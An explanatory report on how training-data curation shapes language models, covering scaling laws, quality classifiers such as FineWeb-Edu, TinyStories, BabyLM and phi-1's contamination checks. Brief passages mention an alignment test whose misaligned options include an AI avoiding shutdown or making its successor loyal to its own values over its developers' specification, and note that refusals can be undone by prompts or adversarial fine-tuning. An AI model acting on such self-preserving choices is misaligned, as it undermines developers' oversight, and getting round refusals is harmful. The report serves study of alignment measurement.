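# How the quality and selection of training data shape what AI models can do and how easily they are aligned

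## How training data shape what a model can do and how easily it is aligned

Data curation means choosing the text a language model learns from. A developer can keep only the best web pages, leave out whole subjects, have another model write new material, or add documents that describe good behaviour. These choices affect what the model can do (its capabilities) and how hard it is to make the model behave as its developers intend (alignment).

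A language model's basic task is to assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Doing this well can involve other tasks, such as translation. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat translated to French is...", which a model continues correctly by translating the sentence.

During training, the network processes real text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers, often billions of them) to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. One full pass over a dataset is an epoch, and large runs usually last only one or a few. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token given a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 and one given a 1% chance has a loss of 4.6. A lower average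 loss means that the model imitates the corpus more closely, whatever the corpus contains. Nothing in the procedure favours true text over false or polite text over abusive, so any such preference has to come from the choice of text.

### The three stages of training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built models with 6.9 billion parameters. Pretraining, the main run, covered 500 billion tokens of general web text. Midtraining added 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, with some multiple-choice questions mixed in. The result was a base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant. In post-training, it was trained as an assistant on 2.15 million example conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two epochs, and then on 270,000 pairs of replies in which one reply was better than the other. The conversations made up less than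 1% of all the text the model processed.

The boundaries between training stages are loosely defined. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the word for any phase between pretraining and posttraining.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue that post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, and that an ability is extremely hard to remove once it is there. A developer who leaves alignment to this last stage can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a determined user can get around the refusals with a clever prompt or with adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to undo a safeguard. An ability is harder to recover in this way if the model never saw the text that teaches it.

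### How much text, and how large a model

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) described how loss falls as a power law as parameters, tokens and computing power grow. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted the loss formula $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. Compute is roughly $6ND$, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on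 the same budget. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but developers no longer follow it. The rule minimises loss for a given training budget, whereas developers also pay every time someone uses the model, so they train small models for much longer. Llama 3 8B got about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (August 2025) estimated that recent downloadable models had 20 times the 2022 ratio.

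The formula assumes that every token is new and as useful as any other. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) challenges the first assumption, since good text is scarce and developers often repeat it. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) drops the second by adding a quality score $Q$, equal to 1 for perfectly clean and representative data, which turns the last term into $B/(D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma})$. So $D$ tokens of quality $Q$ are worth $D \cdot Q^{\gamma/\beta}$ clean ones. Better text can therefore make up for less text, and to some extent for a smaller model. But it can't reduce the loss below $E + A/N^{\alpha}$, because the penalty for a finite model doesn't change.

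### What a developer can do with text

Filtering is the oldest option. A filter can apply to documents, lines or single tokens, and its rule can be as crude as a list of banned words. For instance, Penedo and colleagues dropped pages on which 12% or fewer of the lines ended in punctuation.

Developers can also repeat or upweight some text so that it makes up a larger share of training than it naturally would. They often do this alongside filtering. After Tice and colleagues removed documents about AI from one version of their corpus, 453.5 billion tokens remained, and they resampled from those to get back to 500 billion. A model learns less from each further pass over the same text.

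Synthetic data is training data that another model, called the teacher, generates on request. A well-known early model trained partly on synthetic data is phi-1, a coding model that used 7 billion tokens of textbook-style data. A teacher generated about 1 billion of those tokens, and the rest were filtered from the web. Tice and colleagues used several teachers to generate almost 15 million documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations.

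The least familiar option is to leave toxic text in the training data and label it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier methods that attach a toxicity rating to each sentence of the corpus. The hope is that the model learns from abusive text and also learns which text is abusive, so that its developer can later ask for text that isn't.

### How a quality classifier works

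The web is too large for people to read every page, so developers filter it with a quality classifier, a small model that scores every document. FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages from the company Hugging Face, was filtered this way. For example, the classifier might score a page that explains photosynthesis to schoolchildren and has adverts down the side.

Penedo and colleagues first had a large model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching children. Their prompt has the model add up the score one point at a time. Despite its adverts, the photosynthesis page would get one point for giving basic information on a school topic. It would get a second for covering educational matters and a third for being coherent and introducing key concepts from the curriculum. The fourth point is for pages that resemble a textbook chapter,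 with exercises and little clutter, so the photosynthesis page would score 3.

Rating all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb in this way would take far too much compute, so Penedo and colleagues trained a small scorer to copy Llama's ratings. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers that summarise its content, and a linear formula, fitted to 410,000 of the ratings, turns that list into a score. The filter rounds the score to the nearest whole number and keeps pages that reach 3, so the photosynthesis page would stay if it scored 2.8 but not if it scored 2.4. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU hours, and the filter kept 1.3 trillion tokens.

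The scorer sometimes keeps poor pages and discards good ones. The documentation for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* gives counts for 46,867 pages held back from training. Llama had rated 4,339 of these at 3 or above. The scorer kept 3,513 pages, including 2,679 of those 4,339. Its precision, the share of kept pages that Llama had rated 3 or above, was therefore 2,679/3,513, or 76%. Its recall, the share of pages rated 3 or above that it kept, was 2,679/4,339, or 62%.

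Lowering the threshold loses fewer good pages but lets in more bad ones. If the scorer kept every page scored 2 or higher, the same counts would give a recall of 98% and a precision of 29%. The better threshold depends on what the filter is for. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), a project that filters web text line by line, accepts some bad lines to avoid losing good ones. For someone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge, missing a dangerous page is the more serious error. Rathi and Radford set their classifier to catch more of the unwanted text when its labels are poor, and accept that this also removes harmless text.

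All these figures assume that Llama's ratings are correct. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. Average scores rose on all three classifiers they tried, which shows that the scores depend partly on style. About 5% to 7% of the pages passed a threshold of 3 only after rewriting. Human raters scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than Llama did, but that gap probably overstates the usual error, because they drew the 100 pages from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

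### Three meanings of quality

FineWeb-Edu is a dataset filtered for instructive text, from which a learner gets a lot per token. Penedo and colleagues compared 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens each. Educational filtering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web pages and Reddit threads, so the filtered text would be a poor choice for modeling how people chat.

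Data quality can also mean closeness to the tasks tested. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) explicitly selects data this way, on the view that "quality is inherently task-dependent". The method ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, using only the questions published for training and screening out the test questions to avoid contamination. Models trained on the selected pages needed 4.7 times less compute to match the accuracy of models trained on unfiltered data, and 2.1 times less to match those trained on DCLM-Baseline, a strong filtered corpus. Models whose data was selected to match the standard benchmarks did best on those benchmarks but lost some breadth elsewhere.

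Quality can also mean freedom from unwanted content, such as slurs or instructions for growing a pathogen. This sense can conflict with the first. A good virology textbook, for example, is highly instructive, but it is also the kind of text a biosecurity filter is meant to remove.

The pages a classifier selects may match none of these very well. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied classifiers that learn to tell a small trusted collection from the general web. In theory, such a classifier gives a page a higher score the more likely the page is in the trusted collection relative to the web at large, so a page can score well just by being unlike ordinary web junk. In their experiments with 350-million-parameter models, stricter filtering mostly improved answers to science questions, but beyond some point the models usually got worse at predicting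 the trusted collection, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing noise.

### What makes a model easy to align

A model is easier to align if getting the wanted behaviour takes less post-training, data or steering and sacrifices less capability, and if that behaviour lasts longer and carries over better to new situations. No single test measures all of these.

Li and colleagues pretrained models of about a billion parameters on mixtures with up to 25% of text from 4chan, a forum with a great deal of abuse. They then steered the models by finding directions in the internal activations that correspond to toxicity and pushing the activations away from those directions while the models ran. They measured how toxic the output still was and how much general ability remained. More 4chan text made the unsteered models more toxic but, up to a point, made the steered ones less toxic, so testing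 only the unsteered models would have misled the researchers.

For dangerous or restricted subjects, researchers usually measure refusal rates after training, both for requests the model should refuse and for harmless ones it refuses by mistake.

Tice and colleagues test models on 4,174 questions, each of which describes a scenario and offers two actions. The misaligned action always brings some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. Tice and colleagues use the share of misaligned choices to estimate what they call the alignment prior, the distribution of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to act as an AI assistant. The test takes little compute and works on weak models. However, choosing once between two written options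 is quite different from acting over a long task.

The remaining measure is persistence, or whether the effects of pretraining last through further training. Researchers give models with different pretraining the same post-training and repeat the test, or they measure how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to restore a removed ability. A model can do well on refusals but still score poorly on persistence, since a little fine-tuning is often enough to undo refusal training.

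### The two claims

Results on matching data to benchmarks give some support to the claim that a small, good corpus can replace scale, but they also suggest a limit. Matching cut compute by a factor of 4.7, which saves a lot of money but is small next to the 1,000-fold range of compute across the training runs. The best filter also kept more of the text as models grew, from the top 3% at $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations to the top 30% at $10^{23}$. A fair test of the claim therefore needs models of more than one size and benchmarks that the makers of the corpus did not consider when choosing it.

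The other claim is that selecting training data carefully makes a model safer or easier to align. These are separate benefits, and filtering the data might improve one but worsen the other. A model that never learned how to grow a pathogen is safer whatever its dispositions. But if a model has to learn what bad answers look like to avoid giving them, removing bad text makes alignment harder. Li and colleagues argue that this happens with toxicity. Rathi and Radford report the opposite for medicine, where models trained on data with medical text filtered out responded better to refusal training than models trained on unfiltered data. One possible reason for the difference is that avoiding toxicity requires a model to recognise a manner of speaking in its own output, while refusing a medical question only requires it to recognise the topic.

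## TinyStories and BabyLM: models trained on very small corpora

In early 2023, language models with about 125 million parameters, such as GPT-2 small, could rarely write more than a few coherent words in a row. English may be too complicated for a network that small, or web text may cover too many subjects for it to learn the basics. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) tested the second explanation with a corpus of two- or three-paragraph stories, all written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that use only words a three- or four-year-old would know.

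### Forcing a teacher model to vary its stories

A model given the same request repeatedly writes much the same story each time, even at a high temperature setting, which makes its choice of words more random. To get more varied stories, Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 basic words. For each request, they picked one noun, one verb and one adjective at random and required the story to use all three. If the list held equal numbers of nouns, verbs and adjectives, there would be 125 million combinations. They also asked for randomly chosen features, such as a plot twist or a moral.

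One TinyStories prompt asked for a story with the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", at least one dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings the roof down on her decorations. Few stock plots would fit all of those requirements. "Textbooks Are All You Need", the phi-1 paper, later used a similar method to vary its synthetic textbooks.

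### Small models against GPT-2

Most of the models that Eldan and Li trained had between 1 and 35 million parameters, and a single GPU could train any of these within 30 hours. To compare them with models trained on web text, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings, many of which stop mid-sentence. Each model wrote ten endings to each opening, and GPT-4 marked the endings out of ten as if a pupil had written them. The average marks were:

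| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency with the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story model, 1M parameters | 6.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Story model, 8.3M | 7.7 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Story model, 28M | 8.3 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| GPT-2 small, 125M | 5.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-2 large, 774M | 6.4 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.9 |

The smallest model in the table did slightly better than GPT-2 small, and the 8.3-million-parameter model clearly beat GPT-2 large, which is more than 90 times its size.

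The test favours the story models, though, because they were trained only on children's stories and the task was to finish children's stories. GPT-2 was trained on general web pages, and its largest version continued a story about a sad talking pumpkin with what reads like a sports interview. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training stories, so the marks it gave may be biased towards its own style.

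The difference in size is also smaller than some of the model names suggest. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) point out that the names of the released TinyStories models don't count the parameters in the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters when embeddings are counted, as they are in GPT-2 small's 125 million.

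### What the story models get wrong

Grammar needs the least capacity, and consistency needs more. Among eight-layer models, doubling the width from 64 to 128 raised the consistency score from 4.5 to 7.1. Depth also matters. In one test story, a park ranger notices a girl called Lucy stuck at the top of a wall after her ladder falls. A single-layer model had Lucy rescue herself: "Lucy quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued Lucy."

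Factual knowledge is patchy even in the better models. The 8.3-million-parameter model had the mother answer yes to "Can cows fly?", while the 28-million-parameter model had her answer no. But the 28-million model also had a mother tell her son that people in France speak English. The largest GPT-2 got the language right but did worse on a simple reasoning prompt, in which Lily likes cats and dogs, asks her mother for a dog and is told no. The 28-million model had Lily ask her dad for a cat instead, while GPT-2 had her dad bring her a Chihuahua. These are single completions, so they illustrate the pattern in the scores but add little evidence for it.

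Eldan and Li also trained models on a version of the corpus in which instructions came before each story, such as a summary of the plot or a list of words to include. They left out every story whose instructions combined a summary with a word list, but a 33-million-parameter model still followed both at once in the example they show. So a tiny model can learn to follow instructions from pretraining alone. But there were only four kinds of instruction, and all were about writing a children's story.

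### SimpleStories

The random words varied what the stories were about, but the phrasing stayed repetitive. Finke and colleagues found that 59% of the stories in TinyStories contain "once upon a time" and 28% contain "there was a little". They also found duplicates and some graphic violence.

SimpleStories, a replacement for TinyStories, has about 2 million stories each in English and Japanese. GPT-4o-mini generated them from prompts that each specify the story's first letter and the part of speech of its first word, so the stories differ from the start. Each prompt also sets a topic, a theme, a style and a narrative feature. The most common four-word phrase in the English stories, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7.5% of them.

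Models trained on SimpleStories, including one with only 1.25 million parameters, scored higher than TinyStories-33M when graded by a GPT-based judge. But Finke and colleagues had also switched to a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, compared with 50,257 for the GPT-2 tokenizer. When they trained the same architecture on SimpleStories with each tokenizer, the smaller vocabulary raised the coherence score by 27 points out of 100. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the tokenizer, though more varied stories may also have helped.

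### BabyLM's fixed budget of words

TinyStories restricts what the text is about, while BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits the amount of training text. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, explain that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. The organisers rounded this up to 100 million words for the Strict track. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years.

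The organisers supply a corpus for each track. More than half of the first corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, with film subtitles the largest source, and about 40% was meant or suitable for children. The organisers score the models on several tests. BLiMP pairs each grammatical sentence with a slightly different ungrammatical one, and a model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. GLUE and SuperGLUE test language understanding after fine-tuning. EWoK, added in 2024, also uses pairs but tests basic knowledge of the world, such as how objects behave.

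In 2023 every entrant in these two tracks had to use the supplied corpus, so the choice of data couldn't decide the result. ELC-BERT won both. It builds on LTG-BERT, which combines several recent improvements to the standard architecture. The best models beat Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words, on the competition's tests.

From 2024, the organisers let entrants bring their own text. GPT-BERT, described in *GPT or BERT* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024), won both tracks that year. The model learns both to predict the next token and to fill in tokens hidden in the middle of a text. Charpentier and Samuel also changed the data, mixing equal parts of the BabyLM corpus, FineWeb-Edu and the synthetic corpus Cosmopedia.

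The 2025 round limited training to about ten passes over the text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that a diffusion model won the Strict prize for language tasks. The Strict-Small prize went to a model that hides the tokens it predicts least accurately. Separate prizes for resembling human readers and learners went to a model fine-tuned on instructions and one that divides its work among specialised modules.

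A small corpus can contain toxic text even when much of it is children's material. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that the BabyLM corpus had a higher proportion of toxic and hateful sentences than the training data of larger models such as BERT, and that models trained on it could produce hate speech. The organisers released a detoxified version for the 2026 round, which also adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

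### Better data, better design or more training?

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case that the choice of training data matters. It estimates that 2024 entries with a purpose-built dataset scored 4.8 points higher on average, those with a new training objective 4.5 points higher, and those with a new architecture 3.5 points higher. Curriculum learning, which usually means ordering the text from easy to hard, was the most popular approach and was associated with lower scores. But teams chose their own methods, many combined several, and the estimates didn't adjust for computing power, which the paper separately found to predict higher scores.

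GPT-BERT shows how much computing power can be used to train on a small corpus. Its Strict version trained on about 31 billion tokens, or roughly 200 passes over 100 million words. The BabyLM organisers' LTG-BERT baseline scored 69 on BLiMP in 2024, while the LTG-BERT that Charpentier and Samuel used for comparison scored 85. They suggest that the weaker baselines scored lower mostly because they had less training.

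Charpentier and Samuel also retrained the 10-million-word GPT-BERT on each source alone. Using only the BabyLM corpus lowered the BLiMP score by just 0.2 points and the EWoK score by 2. Using only FineWeb-Edu lowered BLiMP by 0.4 points but raised the score on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, by 1.1. Using only Cosmopedia lowered BLiMP by 7.1 points. A poor choice of corpus could therefore substantially weaken a model's grammar, but the mixture improved little on the standard BabyLM corpus.

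For the 2025 baselines, the organisers trained GPT-BERT and GPT-2 small on the same 100 million words for ten epochs each. GPT-2 averaged 55.4 on the language tasks, and the best GPT-BERT variant averaged 63.0. The diffusion model that won the track averaged 58.4, as baselines were not eligible to win. Some of GPT-BERT's lead over GPT-2 may come from better training settings, since the organisers call their GPT-2 naive, but none of it comes from better text. The link between computing power and scores had also mostly disappeared in the two text tracks once the limit on passes through the data was in place.

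Most of the gains at the top of BabyLM seem to come from architecture, training objective and, before 2025, repeated training on the same text. The choice of text does affect which skills a model is good at. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained matched pairs of models on the BabyLM corpus and on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose age also limits what a model can learn from it. The BabyLM models did better on BLiMP in all 20 comparisons. The *Britannica* models did better in 18 of 20 on entity tracking, which tests whether a model can follow what is in a set of boxes as objects move in and out. The two groups scored about equally on world knowledge.

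When trained on 10 million words, their main small models scored 7.6 points higher on BLiMP with BabyLM text and 19.6 points higher on entity tracking with *Britannica*. The entity-tracking advantage shrank to 4.9 points with 37 million words and varied a good deal between training runs, so only its direction is reasonably certain. *Britannica* may help with entity tracking because its articles average over 1,000 words and stay on one subject, while the average document in the BabyLM corpus has fewer than nine words.

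### Fluency in a small world

TinyStories shows that a model needs far fewer parameters to write fluently if it only has to write about a small world. This doesn't show that good data can replace scale in general, because narrowing the subject matter makes the task easier. In the loss formula $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, better text acts like a larger $D$, the amount of training data. Narrowing the subject matter lowers $E$, the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are, because simple stories are more predictable than the web. It presumably also lowers $A/N^{\alpha}$, the penalty for a small model, because there is less to learn.

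The losses that Eldan and Li report fit this reading. Among their eight-layer models, loss on held-out stories fell from 2.08 at a width of 64 to 1.20 at a width of 512, and was still 1.20 at a width of 1,024. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones might have improved with longer training. But the model with a width of 512, which has about 28 million parameters, seems to have already learned most of what it could from the stories. On web text, we would expect loss to keep falling well beyond that size.

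BabyLM's text is less restricted, and models trained on it show a clear gap between fluency and knowledge. In 2024, GPT-BERT came within 2.5 points of the human score on BLiMP. Its EWoK score was the best of the round, but it was only 58.4, where guessing gives 50. Hu and colleagues suggest that the text may not contain the knowledge EWoK tests, or that current architectures learn linguistic patterns more easily than facts about the world. Unfamiliar words can't be the main reason, because the organisers had removed test items with words that were rare or absent in their corpora. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that scored 59.54 on EWoK, which it reports as the highest score on the Strict leaderboard.

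BabyLM models are also hard to direct with a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to replace the fine-tuning in GLUE with prompting, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn a task from a prompt. A developer who wants a new behaviour from such a model generally has to fine-tune it.

The story corpora aren't very small by BabyLM's standards. SimpleStories averages 225 words per story, so its English half comes to about 450 million words, more than four times the Strict budget. A teacher model trained on a far larger corpus generated all of those words.

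## phi-1: a coding model trained on 7 billion tokens of textbook-style data

In June 2023, Microsoft Research released phi-1, a small model that writes short Python functions. Its makers included Eldan and Li, who had just built TinyStories, and the project applied the idea behind TinyStories to a practical skill. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that phi-1 beat almost all open coding models on two standard tests, even though those models were about ten times larger and their datasets about a hundred times larger.

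phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters and saw about 54 billion tokens in training, counting repeats. StarCoder, a leading open model of the time, had 15.5 billion parameters and saw about a trillion. By the approximation $6ND$, StarCoder took about 220 times as much compute. That comparison leaves out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the much larger OpenAI models that rated some of phi-1's data and wrote some of the rest.

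### HumanEval and pass@1

Most of the evidence about phi-1 comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems from OpenAI. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because public code already includes solutions to many published exercises (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). Each problem gives a function's name, its inputs and a docstring (a short description of what the function should do), and the model writes the function's code.

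One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions in a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, so 5 and 7 are in positions 0 and 2. An answer counts as correct only if it passes all of a problem's tests, and problems have 7.7 tests on average. Codex, OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter coding model, had a 17% chance of solving the odd-number problem in a single attempt.

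The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating $n$ attempts at each problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging this quantity over all the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With $k = 1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, so a problem with 50 correct attempts out of 200 has a pass@1 of 25%. Codex scored 28.8% on pass@1 and 70.2% on pass@100.

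Gunasekar and colleagues allowed one attempt per problem, so phi-1's pass@1 is the share of the 164 problems it solved. Each problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, which matters when comparing close scores.

### The recipe

The usual source of training code was The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed programs. Gunasekar and colleagues looked through random samples and found many of them poor teaching material. Some made no sense without other files, and others only set constants or arranged buttons. Interesting algorithms were often buried in long, badly documented functions. They wanted data with the strengths of a good textbook, so quality in their project means how much the code teaches someone learning basic programming.

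They began with about 35 billion tokens from the Python part of The Stack and posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Their filter worked much like the later one behind FineWeb-Edu. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their educational value to a student learning basic coding concepts. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the ratings from embeddings of the code. The filter kept about 6 billion tokens. In one pair of examples, it gave a high rating to short, documented functions for measuring distances between vectors and a low rating to a class that mostly sets starting values for a text-editor plugin.

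GPT-3.5 then generated just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks, which mix explanation with code. One passage defines a singular matrix as one whose determinant is zero and gives a function that checks for this. To keep the textbooks from being repetitive, Gunasekar and colleagues varied the topic and the intended audience.

The filtered code and the textbooks made up the pretraining data. Training made about eight passes over them, took under four days on eight GPUs, and produced a base model called phi-1-base.

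For the last step, GPT-3.5 wrote about 880,000 exercises totaling 180 million tokens. Each has a function name and a docstring followed by a solution, the same format as HumanEval. In one, the function returns the letters of a word that a player hasn't guessed yet. Constraints on the function names kept the exercises varied. Fine-tuning phi-1-base on the exercises took another seven hours and produced phi-1. The reported batch size and number of steps imply up to 17 passes over the exercises.

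### What each ingredient added

Gunasekar and colleagues also trained smaller models with 350 million parameters, which let us compare the ingredients. The counts of solved problems in this table were calculated from the percentages.

| Training data, 350M model | HumanEval | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 12.19% | 20 |
| Filtered code | 17.68% | 29 |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.12% | 33 |
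| Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises | 45% | 74 |

The filter clearly helped. The model trained on unfiltered code had stopped improving by 200 billion tokens, and the one trained on filtered code outperformed it after about 75 billion. Adding the textbooks let the model solve only four more problems, which could easily be due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from the exercises, which are less than 3% of the data. After training on them, the 350-million-parameter model solved about 41 more problems, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model solved about 35 more, raising its score from 29% to 50.6%. The smaller model with the exercises scored 16 percentage points higher than the larger model without them.

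The exercises were only ever added to models pretrained on the filtered code and textbooks, so the results don't settle how much the pretraining data mattered. A model pretrained on ordinary code might have gained just as much from the exercises. A result cited in *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for this. WizardCoder, a version of the conventionally pretrained Code Llama fine-tuned on data distilled from OpenAI's models, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, almost 20 points above Code Llama's 53.7%.

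The filter had mixed results in a later experiment. Wei, Han and Samdani (2024), in *Arctic-SnowCoder*, trained a partly trained code model with 1.3 billion parameters on 10 billion more tokens, chosen in several ways. They tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. With randomly chosen code, it scored 15.9% on HumanEval and 30.7% on MBPP. With code chosen for educational value, HumanEval rose to 19.5% but MBPP fell to 27.8%. The best results, 22.0% and 40.2%, came from code chosen by a classifier trained to recognise good code files and worked examples of instructions. Wei and colleagues conclude that data is good when it resembles the tasks the model will face, and that phi-1's emphasis on educational value favours simple benchmarks. The fall on MBPP doesn't quite fit the claim about simple benchmarks, since MBPP is simple too.

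Educational filters for code are still in use. *Stack-Edu* is an open dataset built like phi-1's, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct rating 500,000 pieces of code. According to *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), the filter kept 125 billion of about 450 billion tokens, and models trained on the filtered code did better on HumanEval than models trained on unfiltered code. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model whose developers chose its Python files with the Stack-Edu classifier, using a stricter threshold in the later stage of training.

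### Better at tasks the exercises didn't cover

The exercises use almost nothing beyond Python's basic libraries, but phi-1 was also better than phi-1-base at using other libraries. Gunasekar and colleagues asked both models for a program in Pygame, a library for making games, that moves a ball at random and resets it when the user presses the space bar. phi-1 wrote a sensible main loop, while phi-1-base used some of the right commands but didn't follow the logic of the request.

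The researchers suggest that fine-tuning helped the model reorganise what it had learned in pretraining. A simpler explanation is that phi-1-base had already seen Pygame code but tended to continue a prompt like any other code file, and the exercises trained it to treat a docstring as an instruction. Either way, a small amount of fine-tuning made the model much better at doing what the user asked, which is one part of being easy to align. But the evidence is a handful of examples that the researchers chose, and it concerns only helpfulness. They didn't test whether their data made it easier to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

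### Did the exercises contain the test?

A teacher model that has seen HumanEval could reproduce its problems in the exercises without anyone asking for them. The standard check is to look for long runs of identical words. Gunasekar and colleagues found four HumanEval problems that shared a run of 13 words with an exercise, and all four were coincidences. In one case, both texts defined the frequency of an integer in a list.

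This check misses paraphrases. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama on reworded HumanEval problems. Its HumanEval score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, although a search for shared runs of ten words detected none of the reworded problems. They also found close variants of 21 HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples that an OpenAI model wrote. Developers still use word matching. For example, the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a filter based on runs of 7 and 13 words.

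Gunasekar and colleagues therefore added a stricter check. They compared pairs of code by overall meaning, using embeddings, and by structure, using abstract syntax trees, which ignore variable names. For example, one HumanEval problem is to find the two closest numbers in a list, and one exercise is to find the two closest holes on a line. The wording is different, but the solutions have the same structure, so their match rate is 1.0. An exercise to find the average of the two closest numbers has a match rate of 0.96.

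They then divided HumanEval into problems with at least one close match among the exercises and problems with none, removed the matching exercises, and retrained phi-1. The table gives the results for the strictest and loosest definitions of a match. StarCoder's scores were obtained with a helpful prompt, which raised its total from about 34% to about 41%.

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained | StarCoder |
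|---|---|---|---|
| **Match rate of 0.95 or more** | | | |
| 71 similar to an exercise | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 others | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| **Match rate of 0.8 or more** | | | |
| 116 similar to an exercise | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 48 others | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

At the 0.95 threshold, the original phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder came from problems similar to its exercises. It solved 17 more of those than StarCoder did and two fewer of the others.

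Difficulty explains part of this pattern. StarCoder didn't train on these exercises and still did twice as well on the similar problems as on the others, presumably because common problems are easier and GPT-3.5 is more likely to write exercises like them. But difficulty doesn't explain all of it, because the gap between similar and other problems was 29 points for StarCoder and 55 for phi-1.

A better test is to retrain phi-1 without the closest matches, about 42,500 exercises. The retrained model solved five fewer of the test problems that resembled training exercises and five more of the others, so its total score stayed at 50.6%. The score should have dropped sharply if phi-1 had mainly been memorising near-copies of the test.

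The heaviest pruning removed 354,000 exercises, or 40% of them. phi-1 then solved 74 of the 164 problems, compared with 68 for StarCoder. Gunasekar and colleagues call this a large margin, but a difference of six problems could be luck. phi-1's own score fell from 83 to 74, which probably overstates how much the original score depended on similar exercises, because the model also had much less data to learn from.

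Pruning can't remove the resemblance in format. Even the most heavily pruned set had more than 500,000 short, self-contained functions with docstrings, the same format as HumanEval's problems. Training on the kind of task being tested is legitimate, and a developer who wanted a tool for writing such functions would do it. But the 50.6% measures only this kind of task and is a poor guide to how phi-1 would do on others. StarCoder's developers had a broader aim, so the comparison favors phi-1.

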